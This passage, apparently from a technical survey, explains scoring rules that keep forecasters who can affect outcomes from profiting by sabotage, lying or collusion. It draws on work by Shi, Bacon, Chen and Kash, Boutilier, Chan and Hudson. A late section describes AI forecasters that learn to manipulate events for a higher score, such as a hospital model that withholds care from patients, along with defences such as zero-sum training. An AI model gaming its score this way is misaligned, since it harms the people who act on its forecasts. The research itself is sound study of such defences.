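p × (score if it succeeds) + (1 − p) × (score if it fails)

which is a straight line in p. Each possible forecast has its own line. An honest forecaster always ends up on the highest line available at her p, so G is the upper edge of all these lines, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex. The slope of G at a forecast q is the slope of the line for q, which is the score for success minus the score for failure.

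The slope therefore shows which way the forecaster would like to push the event. If it is positive she gains by raising p, and if it is negative she gains by lowering it. The rule is aligned when G never slopes downwards. (If the principal wants to prevent the event, G must never slope upwards.)

For the quadratic score, G(p) = 1 − p + p², and its slope, 2p − 1, is negative whenever p is below 0.5. At p = 0.6 the slope is positive, but a team there can still gain by lowering p all the way to 0, where G is higher. A positive slope at the team's current p therefore doesn't rule out a gain from lowering p.

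The slope of the quadratic score is never lower than −1, and a payment of 1 for success adds 1 to it everywhere. With that payment, the score is 1 − (o − q)² + o. Since o is either 0 or 1, o² equals o, and the score simplifies to 1 + 2oq − q². The constant has no effect on what the team does, so we can drop it:

score = 2oq − q²

Now G(p) = p², with a slope of 2p. The team that believes 0.6 faces these choices:

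| What the team does | Forecast | Score if on time | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| Exaggerates | 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| Sits on the fence | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| Sinks the project and forecasts failure | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

The penalty for misreporting is still (q − p)², exactly as before. Sabotage now costs the team 0.36 instead of earning it 0.24.

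A payment below 1 would be enough for this team, because at a chance of 0.6 any bonus above 0.4 makes honest work better than sabotage. A team with chance p needs a bonus of at least 1 − p, so a team at 0.1 needs 0.9. The company doesn't know p, which is why it asked for a forecast, but a payment of 1 works for every team.

The repair also stops the score from rewarding neglect. When a project's probability of success falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the team's expected score now falls from 0.09 to 0.01 instead of rising. That loss is small, though, and troubled projects still get the least encouragement. Raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.3 adds only 0.08 to the expected score, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 0.32. Alignment guarantees only that the team can't gain by harming the project. A company that also wants to encourage effort has to pay more than 1 for success.

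### Several outcomes and uncertain interests

With three or more possible outcomes, alignment can limit what the principal can ask. Suppose a project could finish on time, one week late or two weeks late, and these outcomes are worth 2, 1 and 0 to the company. The company asks for the probability that the project will be on time and the probability that it will be at most a week late. It scores each answer q with 2oq − q², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

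A team with equal chances of being on time and two weeks late answers 0.5 to both questions and expects a total score of 0.5. If it can arrange to finish exactly one week late, it answers 0 and 1 and scores 1. The company gets an average value of 1 either way, but the team would make the arrangement even if it slightly reduced that value.

To prevent this, the company has to give the team the same expected score for all prospects that the company values equally. The team then has no reason to reveal which of those prospects it faces. If the team can shift the outcome however it likes, an aligned rule can reward it only for truthfully estimating the outcome's average value.

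Shi and colleagues also extend their model to forecasters whose actions are limited, in which case more rules can qualify. In this example, the two questions are safe if the team can delay the project but can't speed it up, because a later finish never scores more, whatever the team's two answers.

Another extension covers a principal whose own interests are uncertain. For a yes/no event, the principal only needs to know that it prefers success to failure, not by how much. If it might turn out to prefer failure, a rule that is safe in both cases must have a flat G, which pays the same for every forecast.

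A company may be wrong about which outcome it wants. If it pays for finishing on time, it probably wants working software on time, but the repaired rule gives the team a reason to ship something broken. The company can redefine the event as "finished on time and passed the tests", but it then needs tests that the team can't influence.

### Why the cost grows with the number of forecasters

Asking many people for forecasts needn't cost much if nobody can affect the outcome. Conitzer, in *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory*, describes the usual method, a *market scoring rule*. The principal posts a starting probability, and anyone can change it. Each person who changes it receives the score of the new probability minus the score of the one it replaced. The intermediate scores cancel, so the principal's total payment is the score of the final probability minus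 the score of the starting one.

Suppose the market starts at 0.5 and uses the quadratic score. The first forecaster raises the probability to 0.9, and everyone after her agrees and leaves it there. If the project finishes on time, she receives 0.99 − 0.75 = 0.24 and the others receive nothing, so the company pays 0.24 in total regardless of the number of forecasters.

But any later forecaster who can make the project fail could change the forecast from 0.9 to 0, sabotage the project, and receive 1 − 0.19 = 0.81. If she agreed with the others, she would receive nothing. The company therefore has to give a stake in success to everyone who could sabotage the project, even those with no information to add.

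The company could pay each forecaster separately with the repaired score. A forecast of 0.9 then earns 0.99 if the project succeeds, so the company pays a total of 9.9 if ten people make that forecast and 99 if a hundred do. It can't recover the money by charging people to take part. Someone who is sure that the project will fail expects to earn 0 under this rule, so even a small fee would drive away the person with the most useful warning.

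Shi and colleagues prove that no design can avoid this. In the worst case, any aligned mechanism with *n* forecasters costs the principal an amount proportional to *n* times what it would pay without alignment. They call this the overpayment result and find a similar one when the principal's interests are uncertain or the forecasters' actions are limited.

The comparison makes sense only if both mechanisms reward information equally well, since a principal could always cut its costs by paying everyone almost nothing. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) correct their measure of this in an erratum. A rule "provides incentive *c*" if a lazy forecaster who always gives the same answer, whatever that answer is, risks earning at least *c* less than an honest one. In the example, the safest lazy answer is 0.5, which earns 0.25 less than honesty if the true chance is 0 or 1. This is true of both the market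 and the separate payments, so all the extra money the company spends goes to preventing sabotage.

Conitzer had already criticised paying forecasters individually because the principal then pays several times for the same information. Aligning the forecasters' incentives with the principal's makes much of this waste unavoidable, but the waste is greatest only when every forecaster could do serious harm. If only three people out of a hundred can ruin the project, and the company knows who they are, only those three need a stake.

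### A worker, a manager and a completion date

IBM project managers used a "Blue Sheet" to forecast how much effort each software task would need. The sheet also recorded the actual completion time. From 2009, IBM used the sheets to score workers and managers, and recognized the top scorers. Bacon and colleagues, some of whom worked at IBM, found some evidence that workers and managers were colluding, although much of the data was self-reported. They then looked for a scoring system that would remove the incentive to collude.

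In their model, the worker and the manager each have some private information about how long a task will take, and the worker decides what to tell the manager before she makes her forecast. He can't finish faster than his best effort allows, but he can take longer, up to some limit beyond which the company would notice. The company sees only the forecast and the completion time, and it wants four things:

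- The worker shares his information honestly.
- The manager forecasts the average time the task would take at best effort.
- The worker finishes as quickly as he can, whatever the forecast was.
- The two can't raise their combined score by agreeing to do anything else.

The Blue Sheet scores met none of these conditions. The pair of rules described earlier, which let the manager and worker gain by padding the forecast, meets only two. The worker does best by working fast once the manager has made her forecast, and the manager does best by forecasting the average. But the worker wants a high forecast and so hides any good news.

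Bacon and colleagues' Theorem 7 describes every (smooth) scoring system that meets all four conditions. Let x be the actual time and m the forecast. The worker's score and the manager's score must each have the form

score = h(x) + G(m) + (x − m)G′(m)

where G is convex and h can be a different function for each person. For a given forecast, everything after h(x) is a straight line in x, so its expected value depends only on the average completion time. That line touches the curve G at m, and because G is convex, no other forecast gives a higher expected score than the true average. This makes the worker want an accurate forecast too, so he shares what he knows.

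The theorem also requires that

h′(x) + G′(m) ≤ 0

for the worker, whatever the values of x and m. The left-hand side is what he gains from one more week of delay. The same must hold for the worker's and manager's scores added together, which prevents collusion. The manager's own score may rise with delay, as long as the worker's falls by at least as much.

### One rule that works

Suppose no task can take more than 20 weeks without the company noticing. If G(m) = m² and h(x) = 400 − 40x, the score is 400 − 40x + 2xm − m², or

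score = (20 − x)² − (x − m)²

The company can give this score to both people. It consists of a reward for finishing early and a penalty for the forecast error. For a task that should take ten weeks, the results are:

| Forecast (weeks) | Actual time (weeks) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 15 | 15 | 25 |
| 15 | 10 | 75 |
| 10 | 15 | 0 |

Under the failed pair of rules, the worker could raise their score from 10 to 15 by padding the forecast to 15 weeks and slowing down to match it. Doing so now cuts the score from 100 to 25. The new rule also works when the duration is uncertain. If the task is equally likely to take 8 or 12 weeks, the best forecast is 10. If it then needs only 8, the worker scores 140 by handing it in at once and 100 by waiting until week 10.

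This is the repaired quadratic score in another form. The score equals 2sŝ − ŝ², where s, the number of weeks saved before the limit, replaces o, and ŝ is the forecast of s. Bacon and colleagues note that they could have derived their theorem from a generalised version of Shi and colleagues' result, but found it simpler to start from scratch. Ofgem's 2004 grid meets the same conditions for a single forecaster. For any given forecast, a company's payoff fell linearly as its spending rose, and it fell less steeply for higher forecasts.

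The rule still rewards speed less on troubled projects. Saving a week is worth 20 points if the forecast was 10 weeks but only 4 if it was 18. It also depends on the company setting a high enough limit. Suppose a task could take 30 weeks, and the pair forecasts 25 under the rule above. Each week of delay then earns the worker 10 points. To avoid this, the company would have to set a generous limit, which raises the reward for speed on every task and makes the scheme more expensive.

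### Splitting a task into parts

A long task usually has parts, and a company learns more if it gets a forecast for each one. Bacon and colleagues let the worker decide whether to forecast the parts separately, since he knows the task's structure best. Separate forecasts can improve accuracy only if the parts are related, because he can then use the time the first part took to improve his forecast for the second.

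When scores can never be negative, the worker always wants to split a two-part task into separate forecasts, even if the parts are unrelated, because he collects an extra payment. Allowing negative scores removes this motive but can give him a reason to work slowly. If he faces a stream of tasks, he might spend ten hours on one and lose 2 points rather than finish one every hour and lose 1 point each time. The paper's solution is to allow negative scores for the parts and pay a bonus when the whole task is done, large enough to cover the worst possible loss. This requires the company to be able to tell a finished task from a finished part.

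Suppose a task has two parts, each equally likely to take 4 or 6 weeks. With probability r the second part takes as long as the first, and otherwise its time is independent. If the company replaces the 400 in the rule with a constant C, the worker's expected gain from splitting works out as

C − 50 + r²

With C at 49.75, the worker splits the task if r is at least 0.5, which is roughly what the company wants. But he never splits it if C is below 49, and always does if C is above 50. The 50 in the formula is twice the product of the two parts' expected times, so the company needs to know those times quite precisely to choose C. If each part takes 5.2 weeks on average instead of 5, the 50 becomes about 54, and a worker with C at 49.75 won't split even closely related parts. But the company is asking for forecasts because it lacks this kind of knowledge.

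Bacon and colleagues simulated a three-part task, running at least 10,000 trials for each of six ways of splitting it, and the results agreed with the theory. When the parts were weakly related, the worker did best to forecast the first part alone and the other two together. As the relationship strengthened, he did better to forecast those two separately if the first had been slow. Raising C changed his best choice from a single forecast for the whole task to three separate ones, but it also raised the average score, which the company has to pay for.

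The paper finds no safe way to let the team update a single forecast as work proceeds, though this would seem more natural. If the company averages all the forecasts' scores, the team can submit many forecasts just before finishing, when it knows the answer. If the company accepts forecasts only at fixed intervals, the worker may slow down to fit in one more. If it weights each forecast by how long it stood, he has a reason to linger over the parts he can predict best.

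Bacon and colleagues planned to pilot a new scoring system at IBM and compare it with the Blue Sheets. They also wanted to see whether scoring would change which tasks people took on, since a team can improve its accuracy by choosing predictable work.

### When the assumptions fail

These results assume that forecasters care only about their average score. Under the repaired score, a cautious team can avoid all risk by forecasting 0, which scores 0 whatever happens, so caution pulls its forecast toward 0. For example, a team that believes the probability is 0.6 and values a risky payment at its average minus half its variance does best by forecasting about 0.41. Under the original quadratic score, the safe forecast was 0.5, so caution pulled forecasts toward 0.5 instead.

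The protection against sabotage is more robust than the incentive to forecast honestly. After any forecast, success pays at least as much as failure, so nobody who prefers more money to less can gain by sabotaging the project, however cautious they are. The company could restore the incentive for honesty too by paying in lottery tickets, with each score converted into a chance of (1 + 2oq − q²)/2 of winning a fixed prize. A team that honestly forecasts a 0.6 probability of success then has a 68% chance of winning, while a saboteur who forecasts 0 has a 50% chance.

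The assumption that forecasters have no large outside stake is harder to drop. Suppose a member of the software team owns shares in a competitor and will gain W if the project fails. That person gains from sabotage whenever W is greater than p. If W is 0.2, sabotage is profitable when p is 0.1 but not when p is 0.6. A company that knows about the shares can add W to the payment for success.

*Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which a firm decides which expansions to approve using forecasts from a forecaster who may gain or lose from them. If the firm knows her stake, it can offset that stake through her pay. If only she knows it, truthful reports become costly, and the firm may do better with an approval rule other than its ideal one. This agrees with Boutilier's findings on experts with an interest in the decision.

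The principal also has to see the true outcome. If workers can pass off unfinished work as complete, an aligned rule makes fraud more attractive. A team that has forecast 0.6 and is going to be late can gain 0.20 under the original quadratic score by persuading the company that it finished on time, and 1.20 under the repaired score. The payment that removes the reward for failing also rewards faking success, so a company that adopts an aligned rule needs better checks on the result.

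Publishing a forecast may itself change the outcome. Chan (2022) shows in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that a strictly proper rule then generally fails to make honesty the best choice, however large the penalty for getting caught in an audit. Paying a flat fee and using audits does make honesty the best choice. For principals who act on the forecast, Boeken and colleagues propose a rule similar to the aligned score, which pays according to the principal's own benefit plus a small bonus for accuracy.

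### When effort costs something

In Bacon and colleagues' model, any reward for speed is enough, however small, because the worker doesn't mind working hard. If the worker does mind, the size of the reward matters. Under the repaired score, raising the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.7 earns the team 0.13 points. If a point is worth $1,000, the team won't make that improvement when the extra work costs it more than $130.

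Research also takes effort. Suppose a team puts its chance of success at 0.6, and a week of testing would show whether the real chance is 0.4 or 0.8, with both equally likely. Testing would raise the team's expected score from 0.36 to 0.40, so at the same rate the test is worth $40 to the team. The original quadratic score gives the same gain, so the company can't use the payment for success to encourage testing. It would have to scale up the whole score, and the cost of preventing sabotage would rise in proportion. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* considers a principal who doesn't know how much effort such research takes the forecaster, and looks for the rule that maximizes the effort she is willing to spend on it.

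*Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) includes costly effort in its model of two colleagues, Alice and Bob, who work on a project and also bet on it. Each week, each of them chooses high or low effort and then updates the forecast under a quadratic market scoring rule. The project's chance of success is the share of weeks in which they worked hard, weighted by how much each person matters. If both matter equally and each works hard in half the weeks, the chance is 50%.

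The results depend on whether hard work pays outside the market:

| Effect of hard work on pay, after its cost | Effort | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Net loss | Always low | Truthful |
| Net gain | Always high | Truthful |
| No difference | Sometimes low | Sometimes false |

When hard work makes no difference to their pay, Alice and Bob may bluff, giving a false forecast early on to mislead the other and then profiting by correcting it. Otherwise they behave as if the market didn't exist, provided the cost or reward of hard work is within a certain range. For example, when the two colleagues are equally important, the proof for the last week of a two-week project requires hard work to cost more than 1/8 of a point. Most of the analysis covers two-week projects, but the result for when hard work brings a net gain also holds over four weeks.

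This is more hopeful than the overpayment theorem, under which the company has to give every forecaster a stake in success. Di and colleagues need no such subsidy because wages already give forecasters that stake. A company that already pays well for good work may therefore be able to run a small forecasting scheme safely at little extra cost. But a market doesn't help if hard work leaves people worse off. In that case, Alice and Bob slack off every week and correctly forecast that the project will fail.

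The model also leaves out much of what made the problem difficult. Alice's and Bob's pay depends directly on their effort each week, whereas a principal facing moral hazard can't see effort. Di and colleagues reply that a manager can tell over time if someone isn't working hard, and that they assume immediate rewards only for simplicity. And since effort alone determines the chance of success, neither Alice nor Bob knows anything about how hard the project is, which is what a company would most want to learn from a forecast. Among other limits, Di and colleagues acknowledge that they consider only two risk-neutral people, who don't fully anticipate each other's future actions. They call for laboratory or field experiments to test whether costly effort keeps people honest.

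## Forecasts that change the decision they inform, 2010 to 2025

In the sabotage models, the principal only had to wait for the outcome and pay the expert. Regulators, however, usually ask for a forecast to help them make a decision. If the principal acts on the forecast, an expert can influence the outcome through the forecast alone. She may then gain by lying, even if she has no other power over events and no interest in the decision.

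Suppose a company has to choose between two software designs. It asks an outside consultant how likely each design is to finish on time. She won't work on the software and doesn't care which design the company picks. She believes design A has a 60% chance and design B a 10% chance. The company builds the design with the higher forecast and pays her the quadratic score for her forecast of that design. It can't score her other forecast, because nobody will know whether the rejected design would have finished on time.

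| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Design built | True chance of success | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | A | 60% | 0.76 |
| 5% | 10% | B | 10% | 0.91 |

The consultant earns more by talking the company out of A, the better design, because she can predict B's failure more easily than A's success. Her forecast for B is accurate, and the company can't find out that she lied about A because it never builds A.

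Hudson explains that the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is unavoidable if the company always picks the option that looks best and the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike. A rule that treats success and failure differently can do better. According to Chen and Kash, Othman and Sandholm found one, which is the same as the repaired quadratic score from the sabotage problem. Under this rule, the consultant expects a score of 0.36 if the company builds A and only 0.01 if it builds B.

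Even this score gives her no reason to be careful about the design the company will reject. She could put B's chance at 40% and lose nothing. Othman and Sandholm showed that no scoring rule can fix this as long as the forecasts alone determine the choice.

The repaired score also fails in a market scoring rule, where several experts update the same forecasts in turn. Chen and Kash repeat an example from Othman and Sandholm in which the current forecasts are 80% for A and 30% for B. The next expert agrees about A but knows that B's true chance is 75%. If she corrects B to 75%, the company still builds A and she earns nothing. If she raises B to 81%, the company builds B, the slightly worse design. Her forecast then scores 0.56 on average, compared with 0.36 for the one she replaced, so she gains 0.20. Later experts who share her beliefs have little to gain by correcting the forecast.

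### Choosing at random

Chen and Kash proved that a principal can reward honest forecasts about every option if it always gives each option some chance of being chosen. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a simple way to do this, which is to divide the expert's score by the probability the principal gave to the option it chose.

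Suppose the company builds the design with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time, and pays the consultant her score for the design it builds, divided by the probability of building it. If she is honest, it builds A with probability 0.9 and divides her score for A by 0.9, so the two cancel out, as they do for B. On average she earns what she would have earned if the company had built both designs and scored both forecasts, which is 0.76 + 0.91 = 1.67. If she claims that A has only a 5% chance, her average falls to 1.37. The lie no longer pays because the company still builds A 10% of the time, and dividing by 0.1 makes the penalty for her bad forecast ten times as large.

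Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question they know the assistant is unlikely to mark, unless it counts for more when it is marked. The principal can read the forecasts before setting the probabilities, as long as the experts trust that every option will have some chance of being chosen and that the scores will reflect that chance.

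To keep the forecasts honest, the company builds the worse design, B, a tenth of the time, which lowers its chance of success from 60% to 55%. It could reduce the probability of choosing B to one in a thousand, but it would then have to multiply the score by a thousand whenever B came up.

Some options are too bad to choose even rarely. For example, a safety regulator would occasionally have to approve a product that every expert expected to kill people. Hudson argues that human decision makers often can't commit to this, and if the experts doubt the commitment, they again have no reason to be honest about the worst options. Hudson adds that AI forecasters need very large amounts of training data to learn from very rare choices.

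Randomising also requires the right payments. In another example from Chen and Kash, a company chooses each of two designs with probability proportional to its forecast, and pays by a rule that would keep a single expert honest. The current forecasts are 80% and 70%. An expert who agrees with both and is the last to report does best by changing both to 75%, which erases the information about which design is better.

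Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, used properly designed rules of this kind to train simulated agents. The agents learned to combine scattered information in a task where the best choice varied with the circumstances. Trying bad options in a simulation harms no one, but it can in real decisions.

### Paying for a recommendation

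A principal that won't gamble on bad options can ask an expert which option to take, follow the recommendation, and pay the expert according to the result. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer find that every payment scheme that makes an honest recommendation the expert's best choice amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's project.

For example, suppose each share pays the consultant $1 for every $1 million of profit. The company sells her the first share for $0.50 and each further share for $1 more than the last. If she thinks the best design will earn $6 million, each share is worth $6 to her, so she buys six for a total of $18 and expects to get back $36, a gain of $18. If she recommended a design that would earn only $4 million, she would buy four shares for $8 and get back $16, a gain of only $8. She therefore expects to earn more by recommending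 the best design, and the company can infer what profit to expect from the number of shares she buys.

The repaired quadratic score works the same way for yes/no events. A forecaster who answers q is in effect buying 2q shares, each worth 1 if the project succeeds, for a total of q².

Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that the principal can't strictly reward the expert for anything else about the outcome of the recommended option, such as how variable the profit is. Suppose the best plan has ten equally likely outcomes, and a terrible plan leads to one bad outcome for certain. If the company pays for accurate probabilities with a quadratic score, honest forecasts earn an average of 0.1 for the best plan and 1 for the terrible one, so the expert recommends the terrible one. Mixing a small accuracy bonus into the shares reduces the problem, but the expert will still prefer a predictable plan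 to one that is slightly better on average.

This is a serious limit for a regulator that wants to know the chance of a disaster as well as the average result. If the regulator cares only whether a disaster happens, the average is the probability of a disaster. But if it also cares about costs and benefits, it can't use this method to separately reward an honest estimate of the disaster risk. It can still pay for forecasts of facts that the recommendation doesn't affect, such as the results of its own confidential tests.

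The decision maker could also split the job between two experts. One recommends an option and gets shares, and the other forecasts what will happen under that option and gets an ordinary accuracy score. This works even if they know different things, as long as the second expert has no influence over the choice.

When a principal consults several experts, it must not let any of them profit from the project going badly, because that would give them a reason to give bad advice. This makes it harder to reward an expert whose only information is that the plan is worse than everyone thinks.

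Hudson objects that paying in proportion to results requires the principal to put a value on them, which can be very hard. This payment scheme also fails if the outcome changes what the principal values or its ability to report those values. But the principal only has to value the outcome that actually happens, so the objection is strongest where a bad outcome would be hard to recognise.

### Experts with a stake in the decision

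The consultant didn't care which design the company built, but experts often care which option the decision maker chooses. Boutilier gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park or rent a banquet hall, depending on the weekend forecast. The local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and will get a small kickback if the mayor rents it.

Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast chance of rain is at least 50%. The forecaster believes the true chance is 30%, and the kickback is worth 0.30 on the scale of the quadratic score.

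| Forecast | Venue | Expected score | Total with kickback | Total if the mayor deducts 0.30 for the hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Park | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 50% | Hall | 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.75 |

If the mayor deducts the value of the kickback from the forecaster's pay whenever she rents the hall, the forecaster's total gain depends only on the score. Boutilier proves that every payment scheme that makes honesty the best choice is a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. The mayor can keep her threshold secret, because she only has to promise to deduct the right amount for whatever she decides. Keeping it secret without making the deduction would reduce the temptation to lie but not remove it.

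The mayor has to know how much to deduct. If the kickback is worth 0.39 and she deducts 0.30, the forecaster still gains 0.09 when she rents the hall. The penalty for misreporting is (q − p)², so the forecaster benefits from exaggerating by up to 30 percentage points and will say 50% whenever the true chance of rain is above 20%. To limit the exaggeration to 10 points, the mayor would have to multiply the score by nine.

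Boutilier shows that if the principal knows each of the expert's possible gains to within δ, the expert can never gain more than 2δ by lying. The limit falls to δ if the principal guesses consistently, for instance by always using the middle of the range. Limiting the expert's gain also limits the harm to the principal. A lie matters only if it changes the decision, and a small lie can do that only near the threshold, where the mayor has little preference between the venues. Boutilier therefore suggests making the penalty for misreporting steep near the threshold and gentler elsewhere.

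Experts can also refuse to take part. If the forecaster expects the mayor to rent the hall anyway, she can get the full kickback by saying nothing. To prevent this, the principal must ensure that an honest expert always ends up at least as well off as under her favourite decision. That costs little in the mayor's case, but a company may stand to gain millions from a regulator's approval. The regulator would have to charge it that much for a favourable decision or pay it that much for an unfavourable one. Boutilier advises using experts whose interests match the principal's or whose stake is small, but a regulator often can't do this when the company knows the most.

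The model also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event and that the principal always sees the result. Both assumptions hold for the mayor's ceremony, because its location doesn't affect the weather and the mayor sees whether it rains either way. But a firm that decides not to launch a product never learns how well it would have sold, so an expert can again lie about the rejected option without being caught.

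### Forecasts that move the event

A published forecast can also change what the public does. The results on this problem apply to AI forecasters as well as people, although Oesterheld and colleagues have to assume that an AI system has beliefs, which its forecasts may or may not match.

In one of Chan's models, the chance of an event drifts towards the forecast. For example, people who expect high inflation may buy goods early and push prices up. Suppose high inflation has an 80% chance, and a published forecast of q changes this to

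0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25q

A forecast of 80% is honest because it leaves the chance at 80%, and its expected quadratic score is 0.84. But the forecaster gets the highest expected score, 0.851, by saying 95%, which raises the chance to about 84%. Exaggerating raises the score because it makes the event more predictable. Below 50%, the forecaster would understate the chance for the same reason.

Audits reduce the distortion. If the expected penalty from an audit is (q − 0.8)², the best forecast falls from 95% to 85%. Larger penalties bring it closer to 80% without reaching it.

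The direction of the lie depends on how people react. In Chan's other model, extreme forecasts make the event less predictable, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory seems certain. The forecaster then does best by shading the forecast towards 50%. A principal that doesn't know which way people will react can't correct for the distortion. Chan's solution, a flat fee combined with audits, doesn't require the principal to know this, but the auditors have to recognise a dishonest forecast when an inaccurate one may look just as plausible. Chan also notes that it's unclear how anyone would penalise an algorithm for failing an audit.

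Oesterheld and colleagues work out how far wrong the best-scoring forecast can be. Suppose that each extra percentage point in the forecast moves the chance of a yes/no event by at most L points. Under the quadratic score, the gap between the forecast and the chance it produces is then at most

L × (distance of the forecast from 50%)

In the inflation example, L is 0.25 and the forecast is 45 points from 50%, so the limit is 11.25 points, which equals the gap between 95% and 83.75%.

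Other scoring rules can make this gap as small as the principal likes, but they are impractical. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with a very small gap must have stakes that vary enormously with the probability. A human expert might have millions of dollars at stake near 67% and only a few cents near 50%. An AI model trained with such a rule might forecast well in one range and badly in another. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can reduce the worst-case error below a limit that depends on how much influence the forecast has.

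To see how large typical errors might be, they simulated forecasts with five possible outcomes and randomly generated influence. In the 948 runs that finished, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. Shifting about 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another would produce an error of that size. Real influence won't follow their random pattern, so the figure mainly shows that the errors needn't be tiny.

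Keeping errors small doesn't stop a forecaster from preferring some self-fulfilling forecasts to others. In the bank run example, the quadratic score created such a preference. The repaired score, with "no run" as the success, would make the forecaster prefer a lower chance of a run. But its highest-scoring forecast would then be a 2% chance of a run when the real chance was about 8%. A regulator might like the calming effect of that forecast but couldn't rely on its accuracy.

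### How an AI forecaster might learn to manipulate

A person can read the payment rule and work out how to exploit it, whereas an AI model trained to predict past events gets no reward for influencing them. But Hudson suggests several ways manipulation could still arise. A model might choose its forecasts by searching for those with the highest expected score. Developers or customers might keep the models that score best, which would unintentionally favour manipulative ones. Or a model trained on historical data might start to influence events once it could.

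Oesterheld and colleagues propose training methods that ignore the forecast's effect on the event. A developer can publish a forecast, measure the resulting chance of the event, train the model to predict that chance, and repeat. In the inflation example, a forecast of 95% produces a chance of 84%. Forecasting 84% produces 81%, and the forecasts soon settle at 80%. If there are several self-fulfilling forecasts, the starting forecast determines which one the model reaches, so the model isn't choosing an outcome to improve its score.

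This method can fail when the forecast triggers a decision. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of 90% triggers extra care, which lowers the risk to 20%, but if the forecast is then changed to 20%, the extra care stops and the risk returns to 90%. Repeated training would make the forecasts swing back and forth, since no single forecast can come true. A model that maximised its score would forecast 70%, just low enough to prevent the extra care, and 90% of these patients would die.

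The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, but this has the same problem as the software designs. If the model accurately forecast a 20% risk with care, the hospital would provide the care, and the expected quadratic score would be 0.84. If the model falsely forecast a 95% risk with care, the hospital would withhold the care, and the accurate forecast of 90% without care would have an expected score of 0.91.

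### Setting two forecasters against each other

Hudson's solution is to ask two forecasters and pay each one its own accuracy score minus the other's. If they disagree about an option, the hospital acts on the more optimistic forecast.

Suppose both models falsely forecast that extra care would raise the risk of death to 95%. The hospital withholds care, both models accurately forecast a 90% risk without it, and each earns 0. This shared false forecast is unstable because either model can do better by forecasting the true 20% risk with care. The hospital then believes the more optimistic forecast and provides the care. The accurate model scores 0.84 on average and the other scores 0.28, so the accurate model earns 0.56 and the other loses the same amount.

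A falsely optimistic forecast fails too. If one model predicts only a 5% risk for patients without extra care, the hospital will withhold care and discover the mistake, and that model will lose to the one with the honest forecast.

Making outcomes more predictable no longer helps either forecaster, because it raises both scores equally. Hudson proves that if two or more forecasters know the same things, then in every equilibrium (where no forecaster could gain by changing only its own forecasts) the principal picks its best option and the forecasts for that option are honest. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

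The principal doesn't need to randomise. If it also wants honest forecasts for some of the options it will probably reject, it can choose at random among those it finds acceptable, without risking a catastrophic one. It must describe the options in enough detail, though. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, the forecasts can still influence which dish they order there. The extra detail could make the list of options very long, but the principal can split the list in half, ask which half leads to a better result, and repeat with that half, so ten comparisons are enough for 1,000 options.

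Hudson tested the idea on small AI models in an artificial world with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. A simulated principal tended to choose actions with favorable forecasts, and Hudson deliberately trained the models in a way that rewarded influencing its choice. Without the zero-sum score, the models became very accurate about whichever action the principal took, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the principal's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum score, accuracy across all actions and the principal's results both kept improving.

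In another experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Training two slightly different versions of a model against each other removed the manipulation faster and more fully than just taking away the reward for it. This is encouraging, but the experiment used a tiny, randomly generated world, and Hudson calls for tests in more complex settings, especially with real data.

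The proof also depends on the forecasters having the same information. Suppose a company is choosing between design A, which both forecasters know has a 50% chance of success, and design B. One forecaster knows that B's chance is 45%, but the other thinks it is 10%. If both are honest, the company builds A and each earns 0. If the better-informed forecaster says 51% for B, the company builds B. She loses a little for exaggerating, but her rival loses much more for being further off, so she earns about 0.12. She gains by steering the company to the worse design because she knows more about it than her rival does.

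Developers can come close to meeting this condition by training two copies of the same AI model against each other. In Hudson's experiments, small differences between the copies' forecasts did no harm. Regulators will find the condition much harder to meet when they deal with companies, since they ask a company for forecasts precisely because it knows things that outsiders don't.

Zero-sum scores also don't protect against direct sabotage, because a team that can make a project fail can forecast failure, cause it, and outscore a rival that forecast a higher chance of success.

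## Prediction markets open to people who decide the outcome, 2007 to 2026

Traders in prediction markets also win money from each other, and some may be able to cause or prevent the event they are betting on. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. At a price of 60 cents, traders expect to profit from buying if they think the chance is above 60%, and from selling if they think it is lower. Their trades move the price until buying and selling balance, so people read that price as a forecast of about 60%.

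Suppose the software company opens a market on whether its project will finish on time, and the price is 60 cents. A programmer can buy 1,000 contracts at 40 cents each that pay $1 if the project is late. If she then delays it, she collects $1,000 on the $400 she spent. Under a scoring rule, sabotage could earn her one good score at most, but in a market her reward grows with the number of contracts other people will sell her. The company can't fix this by giving every trader a principal-aligned score, because a trader can bet on the project's success only if someone else takes the other side and gains from its failure.

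### Employees who bet on their own projects

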